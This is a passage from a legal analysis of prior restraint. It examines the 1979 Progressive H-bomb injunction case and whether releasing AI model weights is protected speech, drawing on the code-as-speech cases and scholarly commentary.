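The government based its case on two sections of the Atomic Energy Act, both now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. Section 2274(b) makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Section 2280 lets the Attorney General ask a court for an order against anyone who is about to violate the Act. If the government shows that a violation is coming, the court "may" grant a temporary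 or permanent injunction.

Section 2280 expressly provides for injunctions, which answered Justice Marshall's complaint in 1971 that Congress had never authorized the injunction. It might not have satisfied Justice White, who wanted authorization that was "express and appropriately limited", because it covers violations of any provision of the Act and does not mention publication. Section 2274 doesn't use the word "publish" either, the same gap that Gurfein and Douglas had noticed in the Espionage Act. Warren wrote that he was "convinced" the wording of section 2274 included publication in a magazine, but did not explain why.

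### Warren's reasons

Warren began with the heavy presumption against prior restraint and said judges should approach such requests with great skepticism. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of talented scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation develop a bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test, which suggested to Warren that the information was harder to get than the magazine claimed.

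The magazine also argued that other countries would eventually develop the hydrogen bomb anyway. Warren answered that time itself can matter a great deal, citing Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to have much effect on the Second World War. This is a reasonable point, because delaying a weapon's spread by several years has value even if it spreads eventually.

Warren also rejected the idea that an article built from public facts must be harmless. Morland had to know enough to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and had to ask the right questions or make good guesses. Warren mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Few of the people who saw the photograph could have done that. So a writer who assembles scattered public facts can produce something that was not available before. The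 experts had to judge whether Morland had done so.

Morland and Knoll said the public needed the article to judge whether nuclear secrecy worked. Warren saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate the subject. DeVolpi and colleagues had initially taken a similar view, feeling that Morland could have made his case with far less detail. But the details were also his evidence, and without them readers would have had to take on trust his claim that an amateur could discover the secret. Warren was also asking the magazine to justify its choice of content to a judge before publication, which was close to what the Supreme Court had called censorship in *Near*.

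Warren relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but people can repeal a bad law, overthrow a dictator or correct a judge's error. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", and nobody would be left to correct the mistake or exercise freedom of the press.

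The argument has force, because sensible people accept a small loss to avoid a small chance of disaster, and the usual language of First Amendment cases offers little guidance on doing this when the disaster is very large. But Warren relied entirely on how bad the outcome would be and said almost nothing about how likely it was. If annihilation counts as an unlimited loss, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any delay to a magazine, and the government would win whenever an official could describe a terrible enough event. For much the same reason, Justice Brennan had objected in 1971 to restraints based on what publication "could" or "might" do.

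The argument also relied on a much larger harm than the one Warren had found, which was that some countries might build a hydrogen bomb sooner. For that to lead to annihilation, a country would have to decide to build the weapon, succeed, and then use it or start a war that spread. The comparison also assumes that an injunction prevents the disaster. If other countries could already find the information, stopping the magazine would deprive it of its rights without making anyone safer.

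Warren then gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers decision did not help the magazine. First, the Pentagon study dealt with events that were three to twenty years old, while the article described a weapon that still mattered, which is a sound distinction. Second, he wrote that the Supreme Court had agreed that the government gave no cogent reason why the 1971 articles affected national security, apart from embarrassment. This overstates the ruling, because "no cogent reasons" was Gurfein's finding and the Court agreed only that the government had not met its burden. White had expected real damage and still voted for the newspapers. The third reason, which Warren called the most vital, was the Atomic Energy Act.

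### From "surely" to "likely"

Warren also wrote in his conclusions of law that an injunction would be justified even without a statute, because of "the likelihood of direct, immediate and irreparable injury" to the nation. He cited Justice Stewart's 1971 opinion for this, but Stewart had asked whether disclosure would "surely" result in such damage, which is a much stricter standard than likelihood.

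His wording was inconsistent. In one finding of fact he wrote that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" to the United States, which is close to Stewart's test. In others he wrote that the article "could" help a nation move faster and "could materially reduce" the time it needed. When he reviewed the injunction in June, he again found only that publication "would likely cause" the injury. His more cautious findings fit the evidence better, because the Secretary of Defense had sworn that publication would substantially increase the risk of thermonuclear weapons spreading, not that it was certain to cause injury.

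"Immediate" is just as hard to reconcile with the facts. DeVolpi and colleagues found that the article gave none of the sizes, proportions or precise shapes a builder would need, and thought a country starting from it would face a multibillion-dollar development effort. Warren tried to fit the case within *Near* by comparing the article to news of troop movements, and he wrote that nuclear war could now begin without warning. That is true of a country that already has the weapons, but a country without them would still need years to build them.

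An injunction based on the Act could perhaps survive these objections, since Congress might be able to lower the required proof for a narrow class of weapons secrets. Apart from the Act, Warren had only the constitutional exception, and he applied a version that differed from Stewart's.

### The argument over public sources

The government's best-known witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos during the war. He said in a sworn statement that the article described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and that its concepts did not appear in the public literature. He did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew them.

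Theodore Postol of Argonne filed two affidavits (sworn written statements) for the magazine, identifying concepts that were already public. Day also collected affidavits from more than half a dozen well-known scientists, including Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder of Livermore, a government weapons laboratory.

Kidder thought officials had not shown Bethe everything relevant, and in April 1979 he began writing to him. Morland (2002) published their letters with an introduction in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. The disagreement is clearer in the letters than in the affidavits. Kidder sent eight exhibits, including articles from scientific magazines, an encyclopedia entry, and a 1977 letter from Livermore's classification officer. The officer reported that foreign scientists already knew one of the ideas the government treated as secret, and he expected people to be discussing it publicly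 within a few years.

Bethe was not persuaded. He thought a foreign scientist would have to be very astute to connect two of the articles, and added that the most creative scientists do not usually read much. France had competent scientists and a government that badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, but it still took about ten years to develop one after its first atomic bomb. Bethe worried most about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, which had some industry and able scientists but might not find the main idea on their own.

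Kidder wrote in reply that they agreed about what each article contained but disagreed about whether anyone would collect the articles and read them side by side. He argued that any government serious about a hydrogen bomb would set up a competent team and search the literature systematically. Since officials had sworn that the secret was vital, he thought they could not also assume that foreign governments would look for it carelessly.

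Bethe accepted this account of where they differed, but he still wanted secrecy as a first line of defense, even if there were others. He also worried that the article might interest governments that had never thought of building a hydrogen bomb. George Stanford, one of the Argonne scientists, had raised the same worry with Day before the government took any public action. Bethe thought that earlier disclosures were "a slow leak rather than a blow-out", and that without the lawsuit he and Kidder might have found some middle ground.

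In his last note, undated but probably from that summer, Bethe told Kidder, "On exhibits 3 and 5, you are right." Kidder takes this to mean that Bethe finally agreed the secret had been public for years. But in the letter Bethe was answering, Kidder had made two narrower points about those exhibits: that one contained drawings the government's own guide classified as secret, and that the other directed readers to a more explicit source. Bethe may have conceded only those points. Neither side submitted the letters to the court, so Warren never saw them.

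A more serious problem was that the government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. In June both sides formally agreed that one of the reports revealed the three concepts the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

He refused on June 15 in a second opinion, also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Officials had removed the reports as soon as they discovered the error, and he held that such a mistake did not put information "in the public domain" in the legal sense. He acknowledged that whether foreign agents or scientists had read the reports "can only be a matter of conjecture". He also found that recent articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and elsewhere were too vague and speculative to disclose what Morland had.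 In his view, no public source explained all three concepts accurately and in detail.

Warren was probably right about the newspaper articles, since a detailed explanation is more useful than a hint. His treatment of the library reports is much weaker. The government bore the heavy burden, so if nobody could tell whether the secret had escaped, it should have lost on that point. Warren instead held that no one had shown that the injunction had become ineffective.

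He also relied on an appeals court ruling about Victor Marchetti's book on the CIA. That court had said classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure, because readers trust an official source more than a rumor. But Marchetti, unlike Morland, had signed a secrecy agreement. Readers also have good reason to trust a genuine government report on a public shelf, even if it is there by mistake.

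### Secret evidence

Warren had to review secret material to decide whether the article contained secrets. On March 14 he issued a protective order to keep sensitive filings from the public, and the court sealed some of the documents. DeVolpi and Marsh obtained the security clearances they needed to help the defense, and made special arrangements to store classified papers. In June Warren heard the lawyers in camera, meaning in private. He then wrote an opinion, now public, giving his reasons for continuing to block publication. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the government classified the opinion, and the defendants could not get permission to read it.

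The order also restricted what they could say about other people's work. The magazine put the *Sentinel* article in evidence to show that the secret was out. Yet in a June interview recorded by the Minnesota public radio network, MPR (1979), Knoll said, "I'm not even allowed to tell you whether that article was accurate". The rule made sense, because someone who knows a secret can reveal it by confirming another person's guess, but it kept Knoll from making his best argument in public.

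The government had the same problem and handled it badly. To win, it had to swear that Morland's article was accurate. One of its experts, Jack Rosengren, stated in a public affidavit that the article described the basic design concepts of American thermonuclear weapons. Kidder called this wrong, because it suggested that Morland had described all the basic concepts of every American weapon. He also complained that it confirmed the article's accuracy to any foreign reader. The Argonne scientists agreed that nobody outside the government could have confirmed so much from public information, and protested in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The Energy Department classified the letter, but the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, published it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, seven newspapers did so.

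Secrecy had revealed information before, even without a lawsuit. In 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. According to the House committee's report, he concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A lawsuit over a secret is a stronger signal because it identifies a particular text. Bethe accepted that the Progressive lawsuit had drawn attention to the subject, but asked whether the government should therefore let anyone publish major military secrets.

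Warren had no expert of his own. The American Civil Liberties Union suggested an independent panel to advise him on how sensitive the article was, but he thought it would only add more opinions. He decided the injunction on affidavits and lawyers' arguments, as judges often do at an early stage, so he did not see Bethe or Kidder cross-examined. After reading the affidavits, he concluded that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the issues. If so, it is hard to see how the government had met a heavy burden of proof. The *New York Times* complained on March 29 that Warren had "yielded in the end to the authority of distinguished Government witnesses".

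### The Hansen letter

After the June ruling, the magazine asked the Seventh Circuit (the federal appeals court in Chicago) and the Supreme Court for a faster hearing, but both refused. Three Seventh Circuit judges heard the appeal on September 13, six months after the TRO. By then, according to DeVolpi and colleagues, the government had moved away from the test used in the Pentagon Papers case and was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. The *Chicago Tribune* found this "particularly disturbing" in an age when so many public disputes depend on technical questions.

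The judges never ruled on the appeal, because of a letter that Charles Hansen, a thirty-two-year-old computer programmer in California, wrote to Senator Charles Percy. As a hobby, Hansen had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He sent the entries to the Energy Department for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. Hansen had not seen Morland's article. In the letter he described the bomb, using his own reading and the contest entries, to show how much an amateur could work out. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists and officials who, he said, had given away real secrets.

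The department classified Hansen's letter, and the government obtained a TRO to keep the *Daily Californian* from printing it, but copies had reached other newspapers. The *Tribune* told the government it planned to publish parts of the letter and challenged officials to stop it. On Sunday, September 16, the *Madison Press Connection*, a small paper in *The Progressive*'s city, published the letter before the *Tribune* did. The government announced the next day that it would drop both cases because of that publication, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*.

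Neither order covered the *Press Connection*. Warren had restrained the magazine, its staff and its agents, and the order in California concerned a student newspaper. The government could have sued each new publisher it learned of, but it could not sue those it did not know about, and a single missed publisher could make the information public. Hansen had also written his letter himself, so even an injunction binding everyone who had seen Morland's article would not have stopped it.

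DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that the government was relieved. The library reports had already damaged its case, and Hansen's letter let it drop the suit before an appeals court could rule on whether information can be born secret. The magazine printed Morland's article in November.

The Justice Department investigated possible crimes. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from that September, describes officials as more interested in finding who had leaked information than in prosecuting the Madison newspaper. They suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore. In September 1980 the department announced that it would prosecute nobody for violating the Atomic Energy Act or the court orders. White had suggested in 1971 that punishment after publication might succeed where a prior restraint failed. The government did not attempt this here, although it had a criminal statute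 written for the subject.

### What the case left behind

The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, 1979, and no higher court ever decided whether Warren was right. The Seventh Circuit's entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) contains only the case details and the word "DISMISSED".

The First Amendment Encyclopedia states that the appeals court vacated the injunction but that Warren's opinion "continues to provide precedent". The opinion is precedent only in the weak sense that another judge may find it persuasive. A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind any other judge, even in the same district, and this one deserves even less weight because it lost its effect before a higher court could review it. The House committee, which spent nine months studying nuclear secrecy, declined to take a position on the case in its 1980 report.

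The opinion is still useful to a government lawyer because it shows that a judge once applied the *Near* exception in peacetime, to technical information that a private citizen had put together. Warren also said he would have acted without a statute. That passage is the most useful one for anyone trying to stop a release of model weights, because Congress has passed no comparable statute for weights. But it is also one of the weakest, because Warren had a statute and did not need to decide the point, and he reached his conclusion by changing Stewart's test. Anthony Lewis of the *New York Times* nevertheless worried that the six months of restraint would remain "a dangerous precedent ready for use" by later governments.

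The six-month restraint on *The Progressive* was long, but the order against Jay Near's *Saturday Press* had stood for three and a half years. DeVolpi and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the 1979 restraint the longest in American history.

Nobody has publicly shown that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. India said it had tested a thermonuclear device in 1998, as did North Korea in 2017, but no public evidence connects either program to Morland or Hansen. This doesn't prove the article was harmless, because a government that had learned from it would have no reason to admit it, and by November 1979 so much other material was in print that nobody could isolate the article's effect. But the lack of evidence does count against Warren's firmest finding, that publication would cause direct and immediate damage. If the article did any damage, it was too slow and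 indirect for anyone outside a weapons program to identify.

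## Software code cases and whether weights are speech

Before a developer can rely on the heavy presumption against prior restraint, it has to persuade a judge that posting model weights is expression. Jay Near, the Pentagon's historians and Howard Morland all wrote for people to read, whereas a weights file contains billions of numbers for a computer to process. If posting the file isn't expression, an order against it isn't a prior restraint, just as an order against selling faulty brakes isn't. The government would still need a legal ground for its suit and would have to meet the ordinary test for an injunction, but not the much harder test it failed in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case.

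Lawyers call this the question of coverage and distinguish it from protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if courts must consider free speech when the government restricts it, and protects the activity if the government's reasons for the restriction are too weak. How strong those reasons must be depends on the government's aim. When officials object to what a message conveys, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. When officials are trying to control something else, such as noise or traffic, and restrict speech only as a side effect, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the restriction and that interest.

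The government bears the burden of overcoming the heavy presumption against prior restraints, but a speaker may first have to prove that the First Amendment applies. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), an appeals court ruling on computer code, Judge Krause cites a 1984 Supreme Court case for the rule that whoever claims conduct is expressive must show that the First Amendment applies to it. Three days before a release, the developer's lawyers might have to gather evidence of what weights communicate before they could rely on the presumption.

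### Encryption, DVDs and the first code cases

Programmers write source code in a language, such as C, that other programmers can read. Software translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Around 2000, three federal appeals courts considered whether either kind is speech.

The earliest case was about Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as a doctoral student at Berkeley, when exporting encryption software required a government license. The State Department refused him permission to share the source code or an academic paper describing the method. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that Bernstein sued and won. The trial judge held that both the paper and the source code were speech, and even called object code a language.

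In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein on narrower grounds. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the government's argument that code loses protection if it also performs a function. Its ruling covered only encryption source code as cryptographers used it. It expressed no opinion on object code, because the record contained no evidence that anyone used it expressively. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool".

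The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, and the dispute ended before that panel ruled. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, though lawyers and judges still cite it. It is the code case most helpful to a developer, because the original panel treated the export license as a prior restraint. Technology companies and activists often shorten the decision to "code is speech". Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it made the much narrower point that being code does not stop something from being speech.

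In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code he had written to show how computers work. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. A judge would then consider what the code can do when applying intermediate scrutiny to the export rules. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules would pass.

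*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the closest of the three cases to a weight release, because the defendant had put working software online and was fighting an injunction. Eric Corley had posted the source and object code of a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, based in New York, held that commands to a computer are never protected speech, but that code addressed to an ordinary user sometimes is. It treated code that one programmer shares with another as speech, including object code, because some programmers can understand it.

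Corley still lost. The court reasoned that the statute applied to his program because the program could make a computer decrypt a disc, and that this capability was not speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the injunction. A developer could therefore persuade a judge that weights are speech and still be ordered to take them down. But Congress had already banned the tools Corley distributed, so the film studios did not need a judge to create a prohibition.

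### The Third Circuit's test in 2026

Krause's February 2026 opinion is less favorable to programmers. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, was considering a state law on files for 3D-printed guns. It agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges may not assume it covers the code in a given case, because all code performs a function and some code is purely functional. The person claiming protection has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates, if anything.

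Krause rejected the comparison of code with a musical score. She reasoned that playing and composing music are always expressive, and that a score, unlike a computer virus, cannot carry out an inexpressive task just by being written. She did not think a law against spreading viruses violated the First Amendment merely because a virus consists of code. The gun-file company had described its files only vaguely and had declined a chance to add detail, so the court upheld the dismissal of its suit without deciding whether the files were speech.

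Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores, told the Supreme Court in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the ruling conflicts with *Junger* and breaks a 25-year consensus. They are right about *Junger*, since the Sixth Circuit considers what code does only after finding that the First Amendment covers it, but they overstate the consensus, because the Second Circuit had also held that some uses of code fall outside the First Amendment.

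The Supreme Court may settle the point in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The public docket shows that New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response anyway, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. By early December, the Justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

In the meantime, the Third Circuit's approach could matter a lot in an emergency. Blackman and Flores report that two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida called it persuasive and denied another party temporary relief because the filings lacked the facts the test requires. A developer who argues only that "code is speech" could be denied relief for the same reason.

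### The argument that weights only instruct machines

Rozenshtein accepts that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, but he thinks weights mainly tell a machine how to respond to an input. He compares a small model's source code with a printout of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't say what the numbers mean without running the model or analyzing it with a computer. He therefore groups weights with object code and considers them clearly not speech.

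One reply is that people can learn a lot from a model by taking it apart. Orin Kerr, another law professor, answered a similar argument in 2000, in a criticism of *Junger* that Rozenshtein quotes. The best way to explain how a new padlock works may be to hand it over and let the other person take it apart. By the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the lock would then be an expressive means of exchanging ideas about the lock. But people can learn about anything this way, and Kerr adds that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery. If being instructive were enough, the First Amendment would cover all conduct. Krause adopted Kerr's argument.

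Kerr's padlock example refutes the claim that weights are speech merely because they reveal how the model works. But a padlock expresses nothing besides itself, so the example doesn't settle whether weights express something more.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree with Rozenshtein. Both work at organizations concerned with dangers from advanced AI and want policies that would survive in court. They expect judges to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which nobody discusses number by number. They say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the court left that question open, and the Second Circuit later treated object code as speech when one programmer shares it with another. The comparison with object code therefore helps the government less than they suggest.

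Weights also differ from object code in a way that could help either side. Object code is a translation of source code that a person wrote, while weights come from training and were not written by anyone in any form. This could help the government, because it makes weights harder to describe as a programmer's expression. It could also help the developer, because someone barred from posting object code can often post the source code instead, and weights have no readable version to post. The developer could publish its methods, but they would not let a reader examine the model itself.

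In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defend a California bill that would have restricted the release of the most powerful models unless developers could reasonably rule out certain catastrophic uses. They argue that no human writes weights and no human can read them, so weights fail a Supreme Court test for expressive conduct. That test asks whether someone intends to convey a particular message and whether an audience would probably understand it. But Blackman and Flores point out that the Court held in a 1995 case about a parade that protected expression need not have a narrow, articulable message.

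In the most recent contribution, a conference presentation titled *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) conclude that weights are mainly functional, that people don't use them to communicate with each other, and that sharing them is conduct. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable operational assets that someone might steal. This proves little, since people also steal unpublished manuscripts, which are speech. More usefully, they separate weights from the text a model produces, so that a court could protect the public's access to that text without treating the weights as speech.

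### Weights as data and as expression

In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency requested public comments on AI models with widely available weights. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led a joint comment signed by civil society organizations and academics. According to Rozenshtein, they warned that courts "may find" that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue. They relied on the source code cases, which, as critics say, are an imperfect match for weights.

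A stronger argument treats weights as scientific data. The raw output of a seismograph means little to anyone who reads it, but an order forbidding a geologist to publish it would look like censorship. Rozenshtein raises this comparison and answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world.

Krause also doubts that all information is speech. The Supreme Court wrote in 2011 that creating and disseminating information are speech, but she treats this as a remark that did not decide the case. She compares code to aeronautical charts, which courts have likened to a compass rather than a book. The comparison is limited because the chart cases were about whether a publisher should pay for harm its product had caused. A judge might allow a lawsuit over a faulty chart and still refuse to forbid the publication of an accurate one.

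Interpretability researchers could give a developer its best evidence that weights are speech. They measure how parts of a network respond to different inputs, and change some of the weights to see what happens. If they publish the weights, others can repeat the experiment. The *Bernstein* majority relied on evidence of this kind, including the use of source code in peer review. As interpretability improves, the claim that nobody can understand weights will become harder to defend.

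Kerr's objection still applies. A biologist may need a colleague's cell culture to check a result, but the culture is not speech. The researchers' evidence shows more clearly that weights are useful to people who speak than that weights are themselves speech.

The fullest case for protection comes from Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues that the government has some room to regulate algorithms because they are instructions. He classes weights as the data on which algorithms operate, and says that in a language model those data represent a huge collection of human speech. He compares choosing what goes into the collection, and how much each part counts, to an editor's work, and notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated curating other people's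 speech as expressive. He concludes that the weights of a language model are "pure speech" and that laws aimed at them should face strict scrutiny. He does not extend this claim to a model trained on protein structures or the board game Go, which he would treat like other scientific data.

Paradis has a good answer to the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the numbers in a digital photograph either, until a machine decodes them. Courts also protect instrumental music, even though it conveys no clear idea. He argues that a model also has a point of view, since one trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

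But decoding a photograph gives back the picture someone took, whereas running a model produces answers nobody composed. Paradis admits that models transform their source material far more than ordinary file compression does, but thinks the difference doesn't matter under existing law. His division between instructions and data is also less clear than it seems. The program that runs a language model is short and much the same from one model to another. The weights are accurately called data, but they determine what the machine does and account for almost everything that makes one model more capable than another.

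Comparing the developer to an editor is more persuasive when the government objects to a model's opinions. An order against a model because it criticized the President would target expression, regardless of the file's form. Officials worried about biological weapons object to a capability that the developer may never have meant to convey. Their order would suppress the developer's editorial choices only as a side effect, which points toward intermediate scrutiny.

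### Tools, listeners and chatbots in court

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a 2024 law review article, Salib takes a position between full protection and none. He argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking. In his view, the developer isn't speaking because it designed the chatbot to discuss almost anything, including subjects the developer knows nothing about. The user isn't speaking because they wanted something other than their own thoughts, and the AI has no constitutional rights. Salib would still protect the user's interests in hearing the answer and in using the system to write, but less strictly than speech itself.

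On listening, Salib relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American scholars wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had kept out of the country. The scholars had a First Amendment interest, but the government needed only a legitimate and genuine reason to exclude him. On writing, Salib compares AI to loudspeakers, television cables, paper and ink. Courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny when the government regulates such tools for reasons other than suppressing ideas.

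Salib writes about outputs, but his account of tools fits weights at least as well. People run weights to draft, edit, translate and look things up, much as they use a printing press to print. A total ban on language models would therefore raise a serious First Amendment problem even if the weights themselves were not speech. Rozenshtein similarly argues that the government can't ban video games merely by calling their object code functional.

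An order against releasing weights would be narrower than a ban on the model. As Rozenshtein observes, most people don't need the weights to use AI. That matters because courts applying intermediate scrutiny ask whether people have other ways to communicate. But a model on a company's servers is not a complete substitute, because it gives users less privacy and control.

Barthold (2026), a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes regulation of online speech, takes a much stronger view of listeners' rights in *AI + 1A*. He cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that people had to return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. He also cites a 1959 case in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller strictly responsible for the contents of every book, because booksellers would then stock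 fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold reasons that restricting a developer would likewise restrict its users. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissenters to identify themselves. On that reading, it would help people who want to run models privately more than those happy to use a company's website.

Courts have only begun to consider whether AI output is speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, over her teenage son's suicide. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). FIRE, a free speech group that argued against the ruling, quoted Conway as writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output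 was speech. But AP reported that she did recognize users' right to receive it. Together, these two positions are close to Salib's view.

The ruling was preliminary, and Barthold reports that the case later settled. A Georgia state court had suggested that chatbot output could be expressive, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's summary, *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that without protection for output, the government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders. Neither the Florida nor the Georgia case was about weights. Even a firm ruling that chatbot answers are speech would leave open whether the file that produces them is speech, a tool or something else.

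### Strict or intermediate scrutiny

If the First Amendment covers weights, the level of scrutiny depends mainly on why the government wants to stop the release. Corley's DVD program did its harm when a computer ran it, without anyone having to read it. A year before *Corley*, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, the Second Circuit had denied protection to trading software because its makers meant customers to follow its signals mechanically, "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". A model that breaks into computer networks by itself resembles the DVD program. But a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus causes harm only if someone understands the explanation and acts on it. An order to prevent that harm looks like a restriction on what the words convey, which would normally call for strict scrutiny.

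Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein disagree. They say a safety law restricts weights because of what the weights do, not what they express. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. In his own article, Salib also cites *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on where adult cinemas could open. The city had to know what the films showed to apply the rule, but its stated aim was to prevent crime, so the Court did not apply strict scrutiny.

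*Renton* is a weak match for the biological weapons example. The city was concerned about the cinemas' effects on the surrounding area, not about viewers following instructions in the films, and it left the owners other places to show them. The comparison with a fire ban works better for a model that acts on its own, because a fire burns whether or not anyone understands the protest.

Mark and Scher accept that a court might treat a restriction on dangerous text as content-based, but think the government could still win. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban that covered even training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher rightly see this as easier to meet than Justice Stewart's 1971 requirement of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.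 But Congress had passed the ban in *Holder*, and the Court's decision to uphold it does not lower the burden on officials who ask a judge for an injunction against protected speech.

A judge short of time might avoid deciding whether weights are speech. In January 2025, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to a law that could force TikTok out of the US market. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to keep China from collecting Americans' data, and it upheld the law. A judge facing a weight release could make the same assumption, but would still have to choose a level of scrutiny.

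Under the middle position, an injunction faces a slightly stricter test than the intermediate scrutiny applied to a statute. In a 1994 case about protests outside an abortion clinic, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. It declined to treat that injunction as a prior restraint, partly because the protesters could still express their message in other ways. A developer would argue that it has no other way to publish the weights, to which the government would reply that the public can still use the model.

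| If weights are | Support | Test for an injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Not speech | Rozenshtein; Trevino and Nikolich | The ordinary test for an injunction, with no First Amendment scrutiny |
| Functional code, or a tool for speech | *Corley*; Salib | Intermediate scrutiny, and no more burden on speech than necessary, if the order is content-neutral |
| Fully protected speech | Paradis, for language models | The heavy presumption, and probably proof of Stewart's "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" |

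## Emergency orders against digital files, 2008 and 2018

Federal judges blocked the release of technical information in 2008 and 2018, each time about a day after the lawsuit was filed. Neither written order analyzed the First Amendment. The 2008 order lasted ten days, while the 2018 order began a restraint that lasted nearly three years.

### The Boston subway talk

Three MIT undergraduates, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, planned to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference, on Sunday, August 10, 2008. They had studied the fare cards of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway. According to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, they meant to show how someone with an inexpensive magnetic stripe writer could put up to $655.36 on a ticket.

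The MBTA sued on Friday and sought a very broad order, according to the Digital Media Law Project. The order would have barred the students from even saying in public that the system's security "has been compromised", and required them to give the agency enough information to reproduce and repair the flaws.

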